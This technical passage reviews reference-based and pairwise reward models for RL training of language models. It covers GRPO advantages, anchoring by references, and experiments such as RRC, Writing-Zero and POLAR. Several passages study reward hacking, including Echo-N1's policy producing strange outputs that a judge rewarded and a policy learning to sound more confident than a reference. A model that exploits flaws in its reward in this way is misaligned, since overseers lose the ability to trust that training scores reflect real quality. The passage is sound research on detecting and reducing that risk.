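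### Advantages within a group

RRC and many other recent methods use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_m)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_m)}$$

Here m is the size of the group and r_i is the reward of response i. The advantage A_i determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of response i. If four responses earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.21, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

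Adding 5 to all four rewards, or multiplying them all by 10, leaves the advantages unchanged, because GRPO uses only the relative spacing of the rewards within the group. If every response gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Counting wins

RRC stands for ranking-based reward construction. It discards the probabilities and counts wins, in one of two ways:

$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[o_i \succ o_j] \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_i = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[o_i \succ a_k]$$

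The left-hand formula counts the other samples in the group that response o_i beats, and the right-hand one counts how many of n anchor responses it beats. The anchors come from a reference policy, a model that stays fixed during training. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues used groups of eight, eight anchors and α = 0.1, so a response that beats everything scores 0.7 with the left-hand formula and 0.8 with the right-hand one.

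The reward model can also compare the same pair several times, with the winner chosen by majority vote. Wins among samples can form cycles, which RRC removes by looking for the ranking that contradicts as few votes as possible. Leaving this step out lowered the score on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

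Wang and colleagues present anchors as the option that takes less work, but this depends on the number of samples and anchors. Comparing every pair among m samples takes m(m−1)/2 comparisons, while comparing each sample with n anchors takes m × n. With eight samples and eight anchors, comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons and using anchors takes 64. Anchors save work only when n is less than (m−1)/2, for example with 64 samples and eight anchors.

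The table shows results for a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy that reasons before answering, trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models. AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2 scores are the percentage of wins against GPT-4's responses, and MATH-500 scores are the percentage of maths problems solved.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
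| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Probability of beating the greedy reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins against other samples | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against other samples, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 47.4 |
| Wins against fixed anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins against fixed anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

On AlpacaEval2, replacing the probability with wins against anchors raised the score from 35.8% to 39.4%, and voting raised it to 41.3%. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. The improvement over probabilities also appears on the other benchmarks and is fairly convincing. Using wins against anchors scored 0.7 points higher than using wins against other samples, a difference too small to be strong evidence by itself.

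### Do the anchors help because they are fixed?

Wang and colleagues credit the anchors' advantage to the fixed reference policy, which gives a stable basis for comparison. They report 12 matched comparisons between the two ways of counting wins, covering two policies, two sizes of reward model, and training with and without reasoning or votes. Anchors did better in all 12 on both ArenaHardV2 and MATH-500. On AlpacaEval2, they did better in six, worse in five and tied in one.

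Anchors therefore seem to help on some tasks, but stability is only one possible reason. With anchors, each sample is also compared with eight responses instead of seven, the eight are the same for every sample, and they come from a different model. A cleaner test would use eight anchors in both conditions, taking them from the fixed model in one and from the current policy in the other. The training runs also didn't measure anchoring, so they cannot show whether fixed anchors distort scores less than other references.

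Using more anchors improved results, but 8 or 16 gave most of the benefit, and with 256 performance levelled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect that so many anchors from one model become repetitive.

The size of the reward may be another explanation. For policies that reason, the training program added a separate reward of 1 for correct formatting before GRPO rescaled the total. With eight anchors and α = 0.1, the reward for wins is at most 0.8, similar to the formatting reward. With 256 anchors, it can reach 25.6, which makes the formatting reward almost irrelevant unless α is reduced. In a separate test of wins among samples, performance declined once α exceeded 1.

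### A reference chosen before training

Pairwise policy optimisation also keeps its references fixed, but uses one strong response per prompt. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses from the model before training it and kept the one that a scalar reward model scored highest. They call this response the "ground truth", although it is only the model's own best attempt. During training, a generative reward model compares each new response with this reference in both orders, and the reward is the average probability that the new response wins.

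The reference can also enter training through the value model, a network that PPO uses to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Here the final reward depends on a text the policy is not given, so Xu and colleagues tried the value model with and without the reference in its input. Including it gave better results on five of six skills and raised the reasoning score from 36.8 to 39.5. Part of this gain may have another cause, because the version without the reference relied on a scalar reward model trained to imitate the pairwise one, and they attribute its poor results to errors in that imitation.

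They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model with the full method. It scored 52.3 overall on ByteDance's internal tests, compared with 50.9 for ordinary PPO. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The model scored 3.0 points higher than ordinary PPO on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 1.5 points lower on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

Xu and colleagues also varied the quality of the reference while training a smaller model.

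| Reference for each prompt | Overall score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 samples | 40.1 |
| A single sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Stronger references helped up to the best of 30 responses, but results declined beyond that. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to the scalar reward model that picks the reference, since its highest scores are less trustworthy.

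Surprisingly, the worst of five samples made a better reference than a single sample. The proposed explanation is that the worst of five is more stable. A single sample's quality varies a lot from prompt to prompt, so a given probability of beating it means something different each time. This is plausible because, if quality follows a normal distribution, the worst of five varies only about two thirds as much as a single sample. Still, the results in the whole table span 2.5 points and have no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

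### References from the current batch

Several methods avoid separate references by comparing the policy's samples with each other. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks one response at random from each group as the reference for the rest. Its generative reward model, trained for creative writing, critiques two responses and gives each a score from 0 to 10. A response gets +1 if it outscores the reference and −1 otherwise, and the algorithm uses this number directly as the advantage.

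These advantages average approximately zero without any normalisation. Jia and colleagues say the average is zero, but a tie counts as −1, which lowers it. When the reward model votes several times, a response must win every vote to earn +1, which lowers the average further.

If a random reference is unusually good or bad, or contains a superficial feature to which the reward model is too sensitive, nearly every response gets the same verdict. *Writing-Zero* drops a group of 16 responses when at least 13 get the same verdict. This removes a lot of data. If the reward model ranked the responses perfectly consistently, a random reference would be extreme enough to trigger the filter in roughly 40% of groups.

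The filter partly protects against anchoring because it catches a reference that pushes nearly all the verdicts one way. But it cannot catch one that changes the ranking of the responses while leaving wins and losses balanced.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base, a model without instruction training, using either their method, which takes references from the same batch, or GRPO on a scalar reward model. A separate reward model, trained on preferences for their own writing prompts, gave the policy trained with in-batch references 3.84 and the one trained on scalar rewards 2.83. The scalar-reward policy had started to produce gibberish, yet it scored higher on *WritingBench*, a public benchmark, with 8.87 against 8.29.

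The pairwise reward model was less accurate than the scalar model, which had far more training data. On two internal writing tests, it chose the preferred response 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the scalar model. Something other than accuracy must therefore have made the pairwise model's rewards harder to exploit. The reference may explain this, but so may the written critiques or the ±1 limit on the reward.

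The advantage was smaller when training began from a model that could already write well. In a human evaluation of 166 responses, the policy trained with in-batch references won 28 comparisons against the scalar-trained one, lost 18 and tied 120, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

Other methods use more than one opponent per response, which requires more comparisons. According to *IRPM* (2026), the number of comparisons for n responses grows as n² if every pair is compared, as n log n in a knockout tournament, and as n with one shared reference. For 16 responses, comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons, while using a shared reference takes 15.

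*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes the all-pairs method as a baseline, where each response's reward is its win rate. *ArenaRL* (2026) seeds the responses using an anchor, then runs a knockout in groups of eight. Seeding makes a good response less likely to be eliminated early by an unlucky draw. Of the tournament formats tested, the seeded knockout had the best balance of efficiency and performance.

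When every pair of responses in a group is compared, the average win rate is always one half, however good the policy is. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that no policy can raise its expected reward from such win rates, yet GRPO still reinforces the winners and multiplies their effect by K/(K−1) in a group of K. Training then amounts to a contest between the policy's own samples. It can still improve the policy, but the average reward doesn't measure that progress.

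### Fixed or moving references?

RRC and *Writing-Zero* reach opposite conclusions about fixed references. RRC argues in its appendix that when references come from the current policy, the same response can lose reward simply because the references have improved. *Writing-Zero* considered using the best response from an earlier round as the reference, but rejected this because a rapidly improving policy soon surpasses it.

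Under GRPO, a moving reference does harm only if it changes the differences between the rewards of samples in a group. If better references lower every sample's reward by the same amount, subtracting the group mean removes the change.

A fixed reference can have that problem too. In the invented example below, a policy produces two samples whose strengths differ by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, once early in training and again after the policy has improved by 3 points.

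| Stage and reference | Weaker sample beats it | Stronger sample beats it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, either kind | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Late, fixed reference | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.011 |
| Late, moving reference | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.15 |

Late in training, two sampled responses will both almost always beat a fixed reference, so their rewards barely differ. GRPO scales up the small difference, but this also magnifies any noise in the reward. If the reward counts wins against eight fixed references, both responses will usually beat all eight and get the same reward.

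Xu and colleagues see some benefit in this flattening, because it stops training from pushing rewards ever higher on prompts where the policy already does well. Their experiments also suggest that starting with a strong reference can delay the problem.

Both papers' results may be right for their own settings. RRC trained an already capable model on 7,500 prompts, so its anchors probably stayed competitive. *Writing-Zero* began with a base model whose score on the internal writing test rose from 1.23 to 3.84, so responses from the start of training would soon have become useless as references.

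The choice of reference also affects which anchoring errors can reach the policy. When a whole group shares one reference, any offset it adds to the group's scores cancels when the group mean is subtracted. When the samples are all compared with each other instead, a response that lowers the scores of the others gains an advantage over them, because it is never compared with itself.

| Method | Reference | Read beside the sample? | Does it change during training? |
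|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | The policy's greedy response | Yes | Yes |
| RRC, wins among samples | The rest of the group | Yes | Yes |
| RRC, anchors | Responses from a fixed model | Yes | No |
| Pairwise policy optimisation | Best of n from the starting model | Yes | No |
| *Writing-Zero* | One random response from the group | Yes | Yes |
| Log-sigmoid transformation | A score, not a text | No | No |

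### Scoring the reference separately

Scoring the reference separately rules out anchoring, and its score can still enter the reward afterwards.

The log-sigmoid transformation, from a separate group at the University of Chicago and Google, is an early example. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the score r of a scalar reward model with

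$$u(x, y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where r_ref is the score of a response that would be good enough. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and estimated the 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

Subtracting r_ref alone would preserve every difference between responses to the same prompt. Applying σ and then the logarithm shrinks those differences, especially among responses that score well above the reference. For a response 2 points below the reference, a small increase in r raises u by about 0.88 times that increase. The factor falls to 0.5 at the reference and about 0.12 at 2 points above it. The policy therefore gains more from improving a poor response than from improving a good one by the same amount.

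In the paper's example, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. At one setting of the training objective, raw scores would make the policy favour the better response by an extra factor of 10, compared with about 1.01 after the transformation. In experiments with small models, the transformed reward produced higher win rates for the same amount of change to the policy.

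Training may also get some of the benefit of comparing responses when the reward model scores each one separately. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, normally rewards each image with its win rate against the rest of its group. In one test, the researchers instead had a reward model score each image separately, then converted the scores into win rates. Training directly on that model's scores had made the images drift towards a dark style, and converting the scores greatly reduced this drift.

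Win rates computed this way depend only on rank. Three images that score 8.0, 7.9 and 3.0 get win rates of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the policy gains nothing by pushing the top score higher. This suggests that at least part of the resistance to exploitation comes from the form of the reward, which doesn't require showing the reward model a reference. Whether the result carries over to text is less clear, since pairwise reward models may also rank text responses better.

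A separately scored reference can still be a poor correction. *Poolwise* tested such a correction for selecting training data from many prompts at once. It generated 12 reference responses per prompt, subtracted their average score from each candidate's score, and kept the top 30% of candidates. The subtraction preserved the order within every prompt but lowered the average human rating of the selected responses for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

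The subtraction had removed useful information, because the raw scores partly reflected that some prompts had better candidates than others. After the subtraction, fewer of the selected responses came from the prompts with the best candidates and more came from those with the worst. The researchers also fitted a formula that gave the reference average its own weight instead of subtracting it outright. This did not clearly improve on raw scores, changing the average rating by between −0.011 and +0.018 points.

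These results apply to choosing data across prompts, not to training a policy with GRPO. Subtracting a reference score would not change GRPO training, because GRPO already removes any amount added equally to the scores of all responses to a prompt.

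## What do anchored scores do to the trained model?

Anchoring affects training mainly when it changes the score gaps between responses to the same prompt, or their order. A shift shared by all the responses usually cancels out, unless the training program accepts or rejects responses at a fixed score. These conclusions come from the arithmetic of training, because nobody appears to have compared a policy trained with uninformative references to an otherwise identical policy trained without them. A few experiments, some with trained reward models and some with LLM judges, test parts of the argument by removing the references or changing their quality.

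### What the group average removes

When all the samples for a prompt share one reference, subtracting the group mean removes the offset b. The interactions average zero by definition, which leaves

$$A_i = \frac{q_i + c_i - \bar q}{\operatorname{std}(q + c)}$$

where q̄ is the group's average score without a reference. The table applies this to the earlier invented example, in which responses A, B and C score 8, 6 and 4 without a reference.

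| Effect of the reference | Scores (A, B, C) | Advantages (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 6, 4 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Offset only | 7, 5, 3 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Pull halfway towards 2 | 5, 4, 3 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Shift that reorders | 5.5, 6.5, 3 | +0.34, +1.02, −1.36 |

The pull towards 2 does no harm here, even though it is an interaction. It halves every gap between scores, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the gaps. RRC proves that the advantages are correct whenever the reward equals the true quality multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The simple pull rule from the prior-score experiments has this form, so GRPO would cancel even a strong pull of this kind, as long as every sample is pulled towards the same number.

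The cancellation is incomplete if the program adds another reward first. The pull cuts A's lead over B from 2 points to 1, so a 1-point formatting bonus equals the whole lead instead of half of it. Training would then push the policy more toward formatting, even though the formatting reward is unchanged.

Training without GRPO's rescaling is more sensitive to a pull. PPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, and the policy that best balances the score s against this penalty is

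$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(s(y)/\beta\big)$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. An offset multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, so it has no effect on the best policy. Halving the gaps does have an effect, equivalent to doubling β. With β = 0.5, a lead of 2 points makes A about 55 times as likely relative to B as it was in the starting model. If a pull cuts the lead to 1 point, the factor is only 7.4.

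An offset can also survive if the program applies a curved function to the scores. Wang and colleagues point this out in their work on the log-sigmoid transformation, which flattens scores above a chosen reference score. For a response 1 point above the reference, a small improvement counts for 0.27 of its size. If anchoring lowers all the scores by 2 points, the response falls 1 point below the reference and the same improvement counts for 0.73. If the reference score contains the same offset, the offset has no effect, because the program subtracts the reference from each score before applying the curve.

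### When each sample has its own reference

If the samples for one prompt have different references, subtracting the group mean no longer removes the offsets. Suppose two samples have true scores of 1 and 2, but the first sample's reference adds 0.8 and the second's subtracts 0.8. Their scores become 1.8 and 1.2, so GRPO reinforces the worse response and suppresses the better one. With only two samples, the advantages are always +1 and −1, so this update is the exact opposite of the correct one.

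In a revision loop where each answer carries its own earlier score, anchoring could shift each new score by a different amount. If these offsets are random, they mostly add noise. For example, independent, normally distributed offsets with a standard deviation of 0.8 would reverse a true gap of 1 point about 19% of the time, but training over many prompts would still favour the better responses. A systematic link between offsets and quality is worse. The answers with the lowest earlier scores may be the ones that a system has revised most thoroughly, and anchoring would penalise those answers.

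A precaution against bias can create offsets that differ between samples, but a judge that favours the first of two responses gives the same handicap to every sample that appears second. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models to write long texts, always puts the policy's response second to make winning harder and to avoid running a second comparison in the opposite order. Because it is the same for every sample, the handicap works like a slightly stronger reference.

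RRC instead assigns the two positions at random in every comparison. This removes the bias on average, but two samples can receive different offsets. For example, a judge might add 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. If two samples differ in strength by 1, this bias erases the gap when the weaker one comes first in its comparison and the stronger one comes second in its own, which happens a quarter of the time. RRC reduces this problem by adding up several comparisons for each sample.

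### References that are too weak or too strong

When a reference is much better or much worse than the policy's responses, the differences between their rewards shrink, even if the judge is unbiased. The next table compares two responses of quality 1 and 2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, first with a well-matched reference and then with a very weak one. The last three rows assume that each response is compared with eight references of the stated quality and that the verdicts are independent.

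| | Reference quality 1.5 | Reference quality −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker response beats the reference | 0.378 | 0.953 |
| Stronger response beats the reference | 0.622 | 0.982 |
| Difference | 0.245 | 0.029 |
| Stronger response gets more wins | 78% | 29% |
| Equal number of wins | 12% | 62% |
| Weaker response gets more wins | 10% | 9% |

With the weak reference, the difference in probability is only about an eighth as large. GRPO's rescaling enlarges differences due to chance as much as real ones. If one of two samples has more wins, their advantages are +1 and −1, whether the lead is one win or four. These updates point the wrong way 25% of the time with the weak references and 12% of the time with the well-matched ones. Most of the other comparisons with weak references end in ties and give the policy no training signal.

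The calculation is symmetric. A very strong reference, of quality 5, gives win probabilities of 0.018 and 0.047, which differ by the same 0.029.

Lei and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter writing model with several sets of references. Qwen-Plus, an LLM judge, gave each response a reward of 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The table shows the trained model's score on WritingBench.

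| References used in training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The policy's own earlier responses | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus responses | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 responses | 86.15 |
| The best available response to each prompt | 82.51 |

Training against the best references left the policy worse than it was before training. Lei and colleagues explain that it rarely won early in training, so it had few rewards to learn from. Its responses also always appeared second, a handicap that would have made wins even rarer. In the pairwise policy optimisation experiments, which used a trained reward model, results also declined when the references became too strong, but much more gently.

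The evidence about weak references is less convincing. Lei and colleagues write that the policy's own responses soon became too easy to beat, yet training with them worked almost as well as training with Qwen-Plus responses. The 0.18-point difference is within the variation between repeated evaluations. It isn't clear that the Qwen-Plus references were stronger, since Qwen-Plus scores only 77.62 on WritingBench. Qwen-Plus was also the judge and may have favoured its own writing.

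The best references also came from a mixture of models, so that set differed from the others in style as well as quality. The experiment supports the claim that the choice of reference can spoil training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring, because an unbiased judge might have produced the same pattern.

### Preference labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses without scoring new samples along the way. For a preferred response y_a and a rejected response y_b, its loss is

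$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

where π is the policy being trained. The loss falls when the policy makes y_a more likely, relative to the starting model, than y_b. An LLM judge or a reward model often chooses which response is y_a, and the standard loss uses only that choice.

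If the judge grades both responses with the same reference in its prompt, an offset leaves the label unchanged. A pull that keeps the order also leaves it unchanged, unless rounding creates a tie. Suppose two responses deserve 4.6 and 3.4, which a judge would round to 5 and 3. A pull halfway towards 4 turns them into 4.3 and 3.7, which both round to 4. If the judge sees a different reference for each response, the earlier scores of 1.8 and 1.2 produce the wrong label.

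Random mistakes by the judge weaken what DPO learns without reversing it. If the better response should win 90% of the labels and the judge flips 10% of all labels at random, the better response still wins 82%. Mistakes linked to a feature of the text are more harmful. If the judge flips 60% of the labels on pairs where only the worse response resembles the reference, the better response wins just 42% of those labels, and DPO learns to prefer resemblance over quality in such cases.

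In their style experiments, Tripathi and colleagues found that changes in tone flipped about a third of the LLM judges' direct comparisons. They warn that such flips could mislead training, but they didn't train a policy on the labels.

### Accept-or-reject filters

Some systems fine-tune a model only on responses that score above a fixed threshold. An offset does not cancel in this case, even if every response has the same reference, because it can change which responses pass. Its effect depends on how many scores lie close to the threshold.

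Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A filter that accepts scores of 4 or higher keeps 34% of responses for training. Lowering every score by 0.2 reduces this to 21%, a loss of more than a third of the training data. If the mark were 3 instead, the same shift would reduce acceptance only from 95% to 88%. Acceptance rates from LLM judges have fallen by up to 22 percentage points when the prompt included a low earlier score.

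Offsets that vary between prompts change what the model learns from, while a stricter filter may only waste good responses. Suppose the references raise scores by 0.2 on one topic and lower them by 0.2 on another, and true scores on both topics follow the distribution above. With a mark of 4, the filter keeps 50% of the responses on the first topic and 21% on the second. The first topic supplies more than twice as many training examples, and they are worse, with an average true score of 4.20 compared with 4.48. Keeping the few highest-scoring responses to each prompt would avoid this, because an offset shared by all the responses to a prompt doesn't change their order.

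*Writing-RL* uses a similar all-or-nothing rule to choose references. In its full version, each prompt starts with a weak reference, and a single win replaces it with a stronger one. This schedule raised the average score on three writing benchmarks to 84.49, compared with 83.41 without a schedule. But the rule never moves back to a weaker reference, so one mistaken verdict can leave the policy with a reference it can't yet beat. The experiment with the best references suggests this is harmful.

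### Learning to resemble the reference

If a reward model gives extra points to responses that resemble the reference, training rewards the policy for imitating it. The policy normally receives only the prompt, so it can't copy the reference directly, but it can learn features the references tend to share, such as length, layout, tone or way of opening an answer. If training repeats the same prompts many times, the policy may also learn parts of individual references.

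The effect would depend on where the references come from. If they come from a stronger model, rewarding resemblance could improve the policy but also pass on that model's habits. If the reference is the policy's own most likely answer, as in GRAM, rewarding resemblance would discourage variety. A reference from an older, fixed model would pull the policy back towards that model's style. These are predictions, and none of the experiments on GRAM or RRC measured these effects.

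One kind of reward model rewards resemblance on purpose. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, introduced POLAR, a scalar reward model that reads a prompt, a reference and the response to be scored. Its training has two stages:

1. In pre-training, the model reads pairs of responses to the same prompt and learns to give a higher score when both came from the same language model than when they came from different ones.
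2. In fine-tuning, human annotators rank three responses. The best becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst.

The table shows the average score of the policy InternLM3-8B-Instruct on 20 benchmarks after training with reward models of two sizes. The versions without pre-training used the same human rankings.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
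|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| No reference, no pre-training | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Reference, no pre-training | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Reference and pre-training (POLAR) | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Adding a reference improved the policy by 1.9 points with the smaller reward model and by 1.0 with the larger one. Pre-training the reward models on resemblance to the reference added another 3.2 and 2.4 points, respectively. So a reward model designed to favour responses like the reference can train a better policy, at least when the references are good.

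Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy directly on the same reference answers. Its average afterward was 56.44, almost exactly the same as before training. The gain from POLAR must therefore come from more than exposure to the references. Perhaps POLAR rewards useful kinds of resemblance, such as reaching the same conclusion, while direct fine-tuning also teaches the policy to reproduce the exact wording.

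These results don't show that resemblance to the reference is harmless. Many of the benchmarks have a correct answer, and a good reference usually contains it. The averages don't measure whether the policy stopped giving equally good answers that differ from the reference, which is the more likely harm in creative writing or open-ended advice.

Accuracy in ranking responses also did not reliably predict training results. The two sizes of POLAR predicted human preferences about equally well, but a Llama-3.1-8B policy averaged 52.71 after training with the smaller one and 56.33 with the larger. A small anchoring error in a ranking test could therefore have a larger or smaller effect once a policy trains on the scores.

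### Learning to differ from it

The opposite interaction rewards a response for differing from the reference. For example, if a reward model overvalues confidence when it compares two texts, the policy can score higher by sounding more certain than the reference without being right more often.

How confident the policy learns to sound depends partly on whether the reference changes during training. If the reference is fixed, the incentive to sound more confident disappears once the policy wins so reliably that every sample gets the same verdict. A reference drawn from the current policy becomes more confident as the policy does. The incentive then never disappears, because each new sample must sound more certain than the last generation to gain the same advantage.

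*Writing-Zero* takes its references from the current batch, and its reported experiments produced no such runaway result, so a moving reference alone isn't enough to cause one. The reward model must also overvalue a feature that the policy can keep increasing.

A policy can also exploit a judge's weakness without any reference. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on AI companions, an LLM judge rewarded responses for sounding human. The reward kept rising while the policy produced strange outputs that the judge wrongly rewarded. For empathy, the project uses a trained generative reward model and rewards a response only if the model rates it above a high-scoring reference answer. This requirement is stricter, but a response could still meet it through a quality the reward model overvalues.

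## How can anchoring be measured in a reward model?

An experiment can measure anchoring by keeping the prompt and the responses fixed, changing only the reference, and recording how the scores change. It needs several kinds of reference, because a shift could also come from the longer input, from correct information in the reference, or from a score attached to it. It also needs human preferences, because a shift doesn't by itself show that the scores became less accurate. Most of the designs below come from experiments on LLM judges and other general language models, but two of the statistical tools were built for trained reward models.

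### Choosing the references

The test uses a few hundred prompts from the domain where the reward model will be used, with two responses to each. For each prompt, a person chooses the better response without seeing a reference. The preferred response is labelled A and the other B. The reward model then scores both in each of the conditions below, always with the same instructions and with the reference in the same place.

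| Text shown beside the response | Compare with | Confound removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | None: this is the baseline |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | No text | None: this measures the effect of a longer input |
| Weak answer | Irrelevant text | Length of the input |
| Strong answer | Weak answer | Presence of an answer on the same topic |
| Wrong answer in the style of the strong one | Strong answer | Style and length of the reference |
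| One middling answer, labelled 2 or 5 | The same answer with the other label | Quality of the reference text |

A test for anchoring needs a condition with irrelevant text because reward models can react to words that have nothing to do with the response. *Reward Auditor* tested 26 models, most of them trained reward models, on chat prompts. Adding a random username to the prompt significantly lowered 12 models' confidence in the better response, and adding a random web link did so for 13. Without the irrelevant-text condition, a reaction like this could be mistaken for an effect of the reference.

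Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a closely matched control. They asked general language models factual questions after a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and a low or high number. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length. Compared with this control, the low number lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average answer by 14% of the range of options, and the high number raised it by 20%. The rest of the sentence was the same in both prompts, so it can't explain the difference.

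An ordinary passage on another subject, cut to the same number of tokens, is a better control for a full-length reference than a page of Xs, which would look odd in place of an answer.

The wrong reference answer should be believable, such as a copy of the strong answer with one decisive mistake. For some prompts, response B should contain the same mistake. If B's score rises relative to A's when the wrong reference is present, the model is rewarding B for matching the mistake. Lee and colleagues had human annotators check every swapped reference and candidate answer. This step is worth copying because an answer meant to be wrong is sometimes acceptable.

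Testing the same text with two different labels avoids the confound in Li and colleagues' experiment. A label can also give the model information about the scale, so an extra condition should show the same number without evaluative meaning, as in "Document 2". Kapetanovic and colleagues list the lack of a similar control as a limitation of their prior-score experiment.

### What to calculate

The table gives invented scores for one prompt.

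| Text shown beside the response | A | B | Average | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.40 | 0.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.20 | 0.4 |
| Weak answer | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.00 | 0.2 |
| Strong answer | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.05 | −0.1 |

Five quantities describe the effect of a reference. The first is the mean shift, the change in the average score of the two responses. Replacing the weak reference with the strong one lowers A's score by 1.1 points and B's by 0.8, so the mean shift is −0.95.

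When only one reference is used, the measured effect depends on the baseline. The strong answer lowers the average score by 0.35 points compared with no text, but by only 0.15 compared with irrelevant text. More than half of the apparent effect therefore comes from adding any text.

The second quantity is how much the score depends on the reference's quality. If independent graders rate the weak reference answer 1.5 and the strong one 4.5, the average score falls by 0.95 points as the reference improves by 3 points, a slope of −0.32. A negative slope indicates contrast, and a positive slope indicates assimilation. A slope near zero doesn't rule out anchoring, as the warning in the prior-score experiment showed.

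The third quantity is the change in the gap between A and B. The gap is 0.2 beside the weak answer and −0.1 beside the strong one, so the change is −0.3. In the terms used earlier, the mean shift is the difference between the two offsets, and the change in the gap comes entirely from the interaction.

The change reverses the order here, since B outscores A beside the strong answer. Over many prompts, the fourth quantity is the share of pairs whose order differs from the baseline condition. The fifth is the change in agreement with human labels, where agreement is the share of pairs in which the model scores A higher.

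The last two quantities are most useful together. If there are no ties, they reveal how many reversals were harmful:

$$\text{harmful share} = \frac{\text{share reversed} - \text{change in agreement}}{2}$$

If 12% of pairs reverse and agreement falls by 4 percentage points, then 8% of pairs went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The flip rate and mean absolute deviation that Li and colleagues report can't be used to separate these two kinds of reversal.

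A generative reward model that samples its reasoning will reverse its ranking of some closely scored pairs even when the prompt stays the same. Running the baseline condition twice and comparing the rankings shows how often this happens. Only a higher reversal rate when the reference is added is evidence that the reference had an effect.

Random variation also makes it unsafe to define A as the response that scored higher without a reference. Some responses score higher by chance and then score lower when scored again, so the average gap would shrink even if the reference had no effect. Using human labels or a separate scoring run to decide which response is A avoids this problem, as long as the scores from that run aren't used for anything else.

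In the example, the reversal is an error if the human label is right, but the fall in the average score could be legitimate recalibration. Researchers can test this by collecting human ratings of each response on the same scale and checking whether the model's scores move closer to them. The test matters most for systems that accept responses above a fixed score.

### Why prompts are the units

Scoring one response 100 times gives a precise estimate of how the model treats that response, but it provides almost no information about other prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of uncertainty. Applied to an average shift, his formula for the standard error is

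$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)}$$

where n is the number of prompts, K is the number of repeated measurements per prompt, τ is the standard deviation of the true shift across prompts, and σ is the random variation between repeats. More repeats reduce only the second term. The table compares three ways to make 2,000 measurements when τ and σ are both 0.5.

| Design | Correct standard error | Standard error if all measurements were independent |
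|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, 100 repeats | 0.112 | 0.016 |
| 400 prompts, 5 repeats | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| 2,000 prompts, 1 repeat | 0.016 | 0.016 |

With 20 prompts, treating every measurement as independent would give a 95% interval of about ±0.03 instead of ±0.22, so many null effects would look significant. Kapetanovic and colleagues avoided this by resampling tasks.

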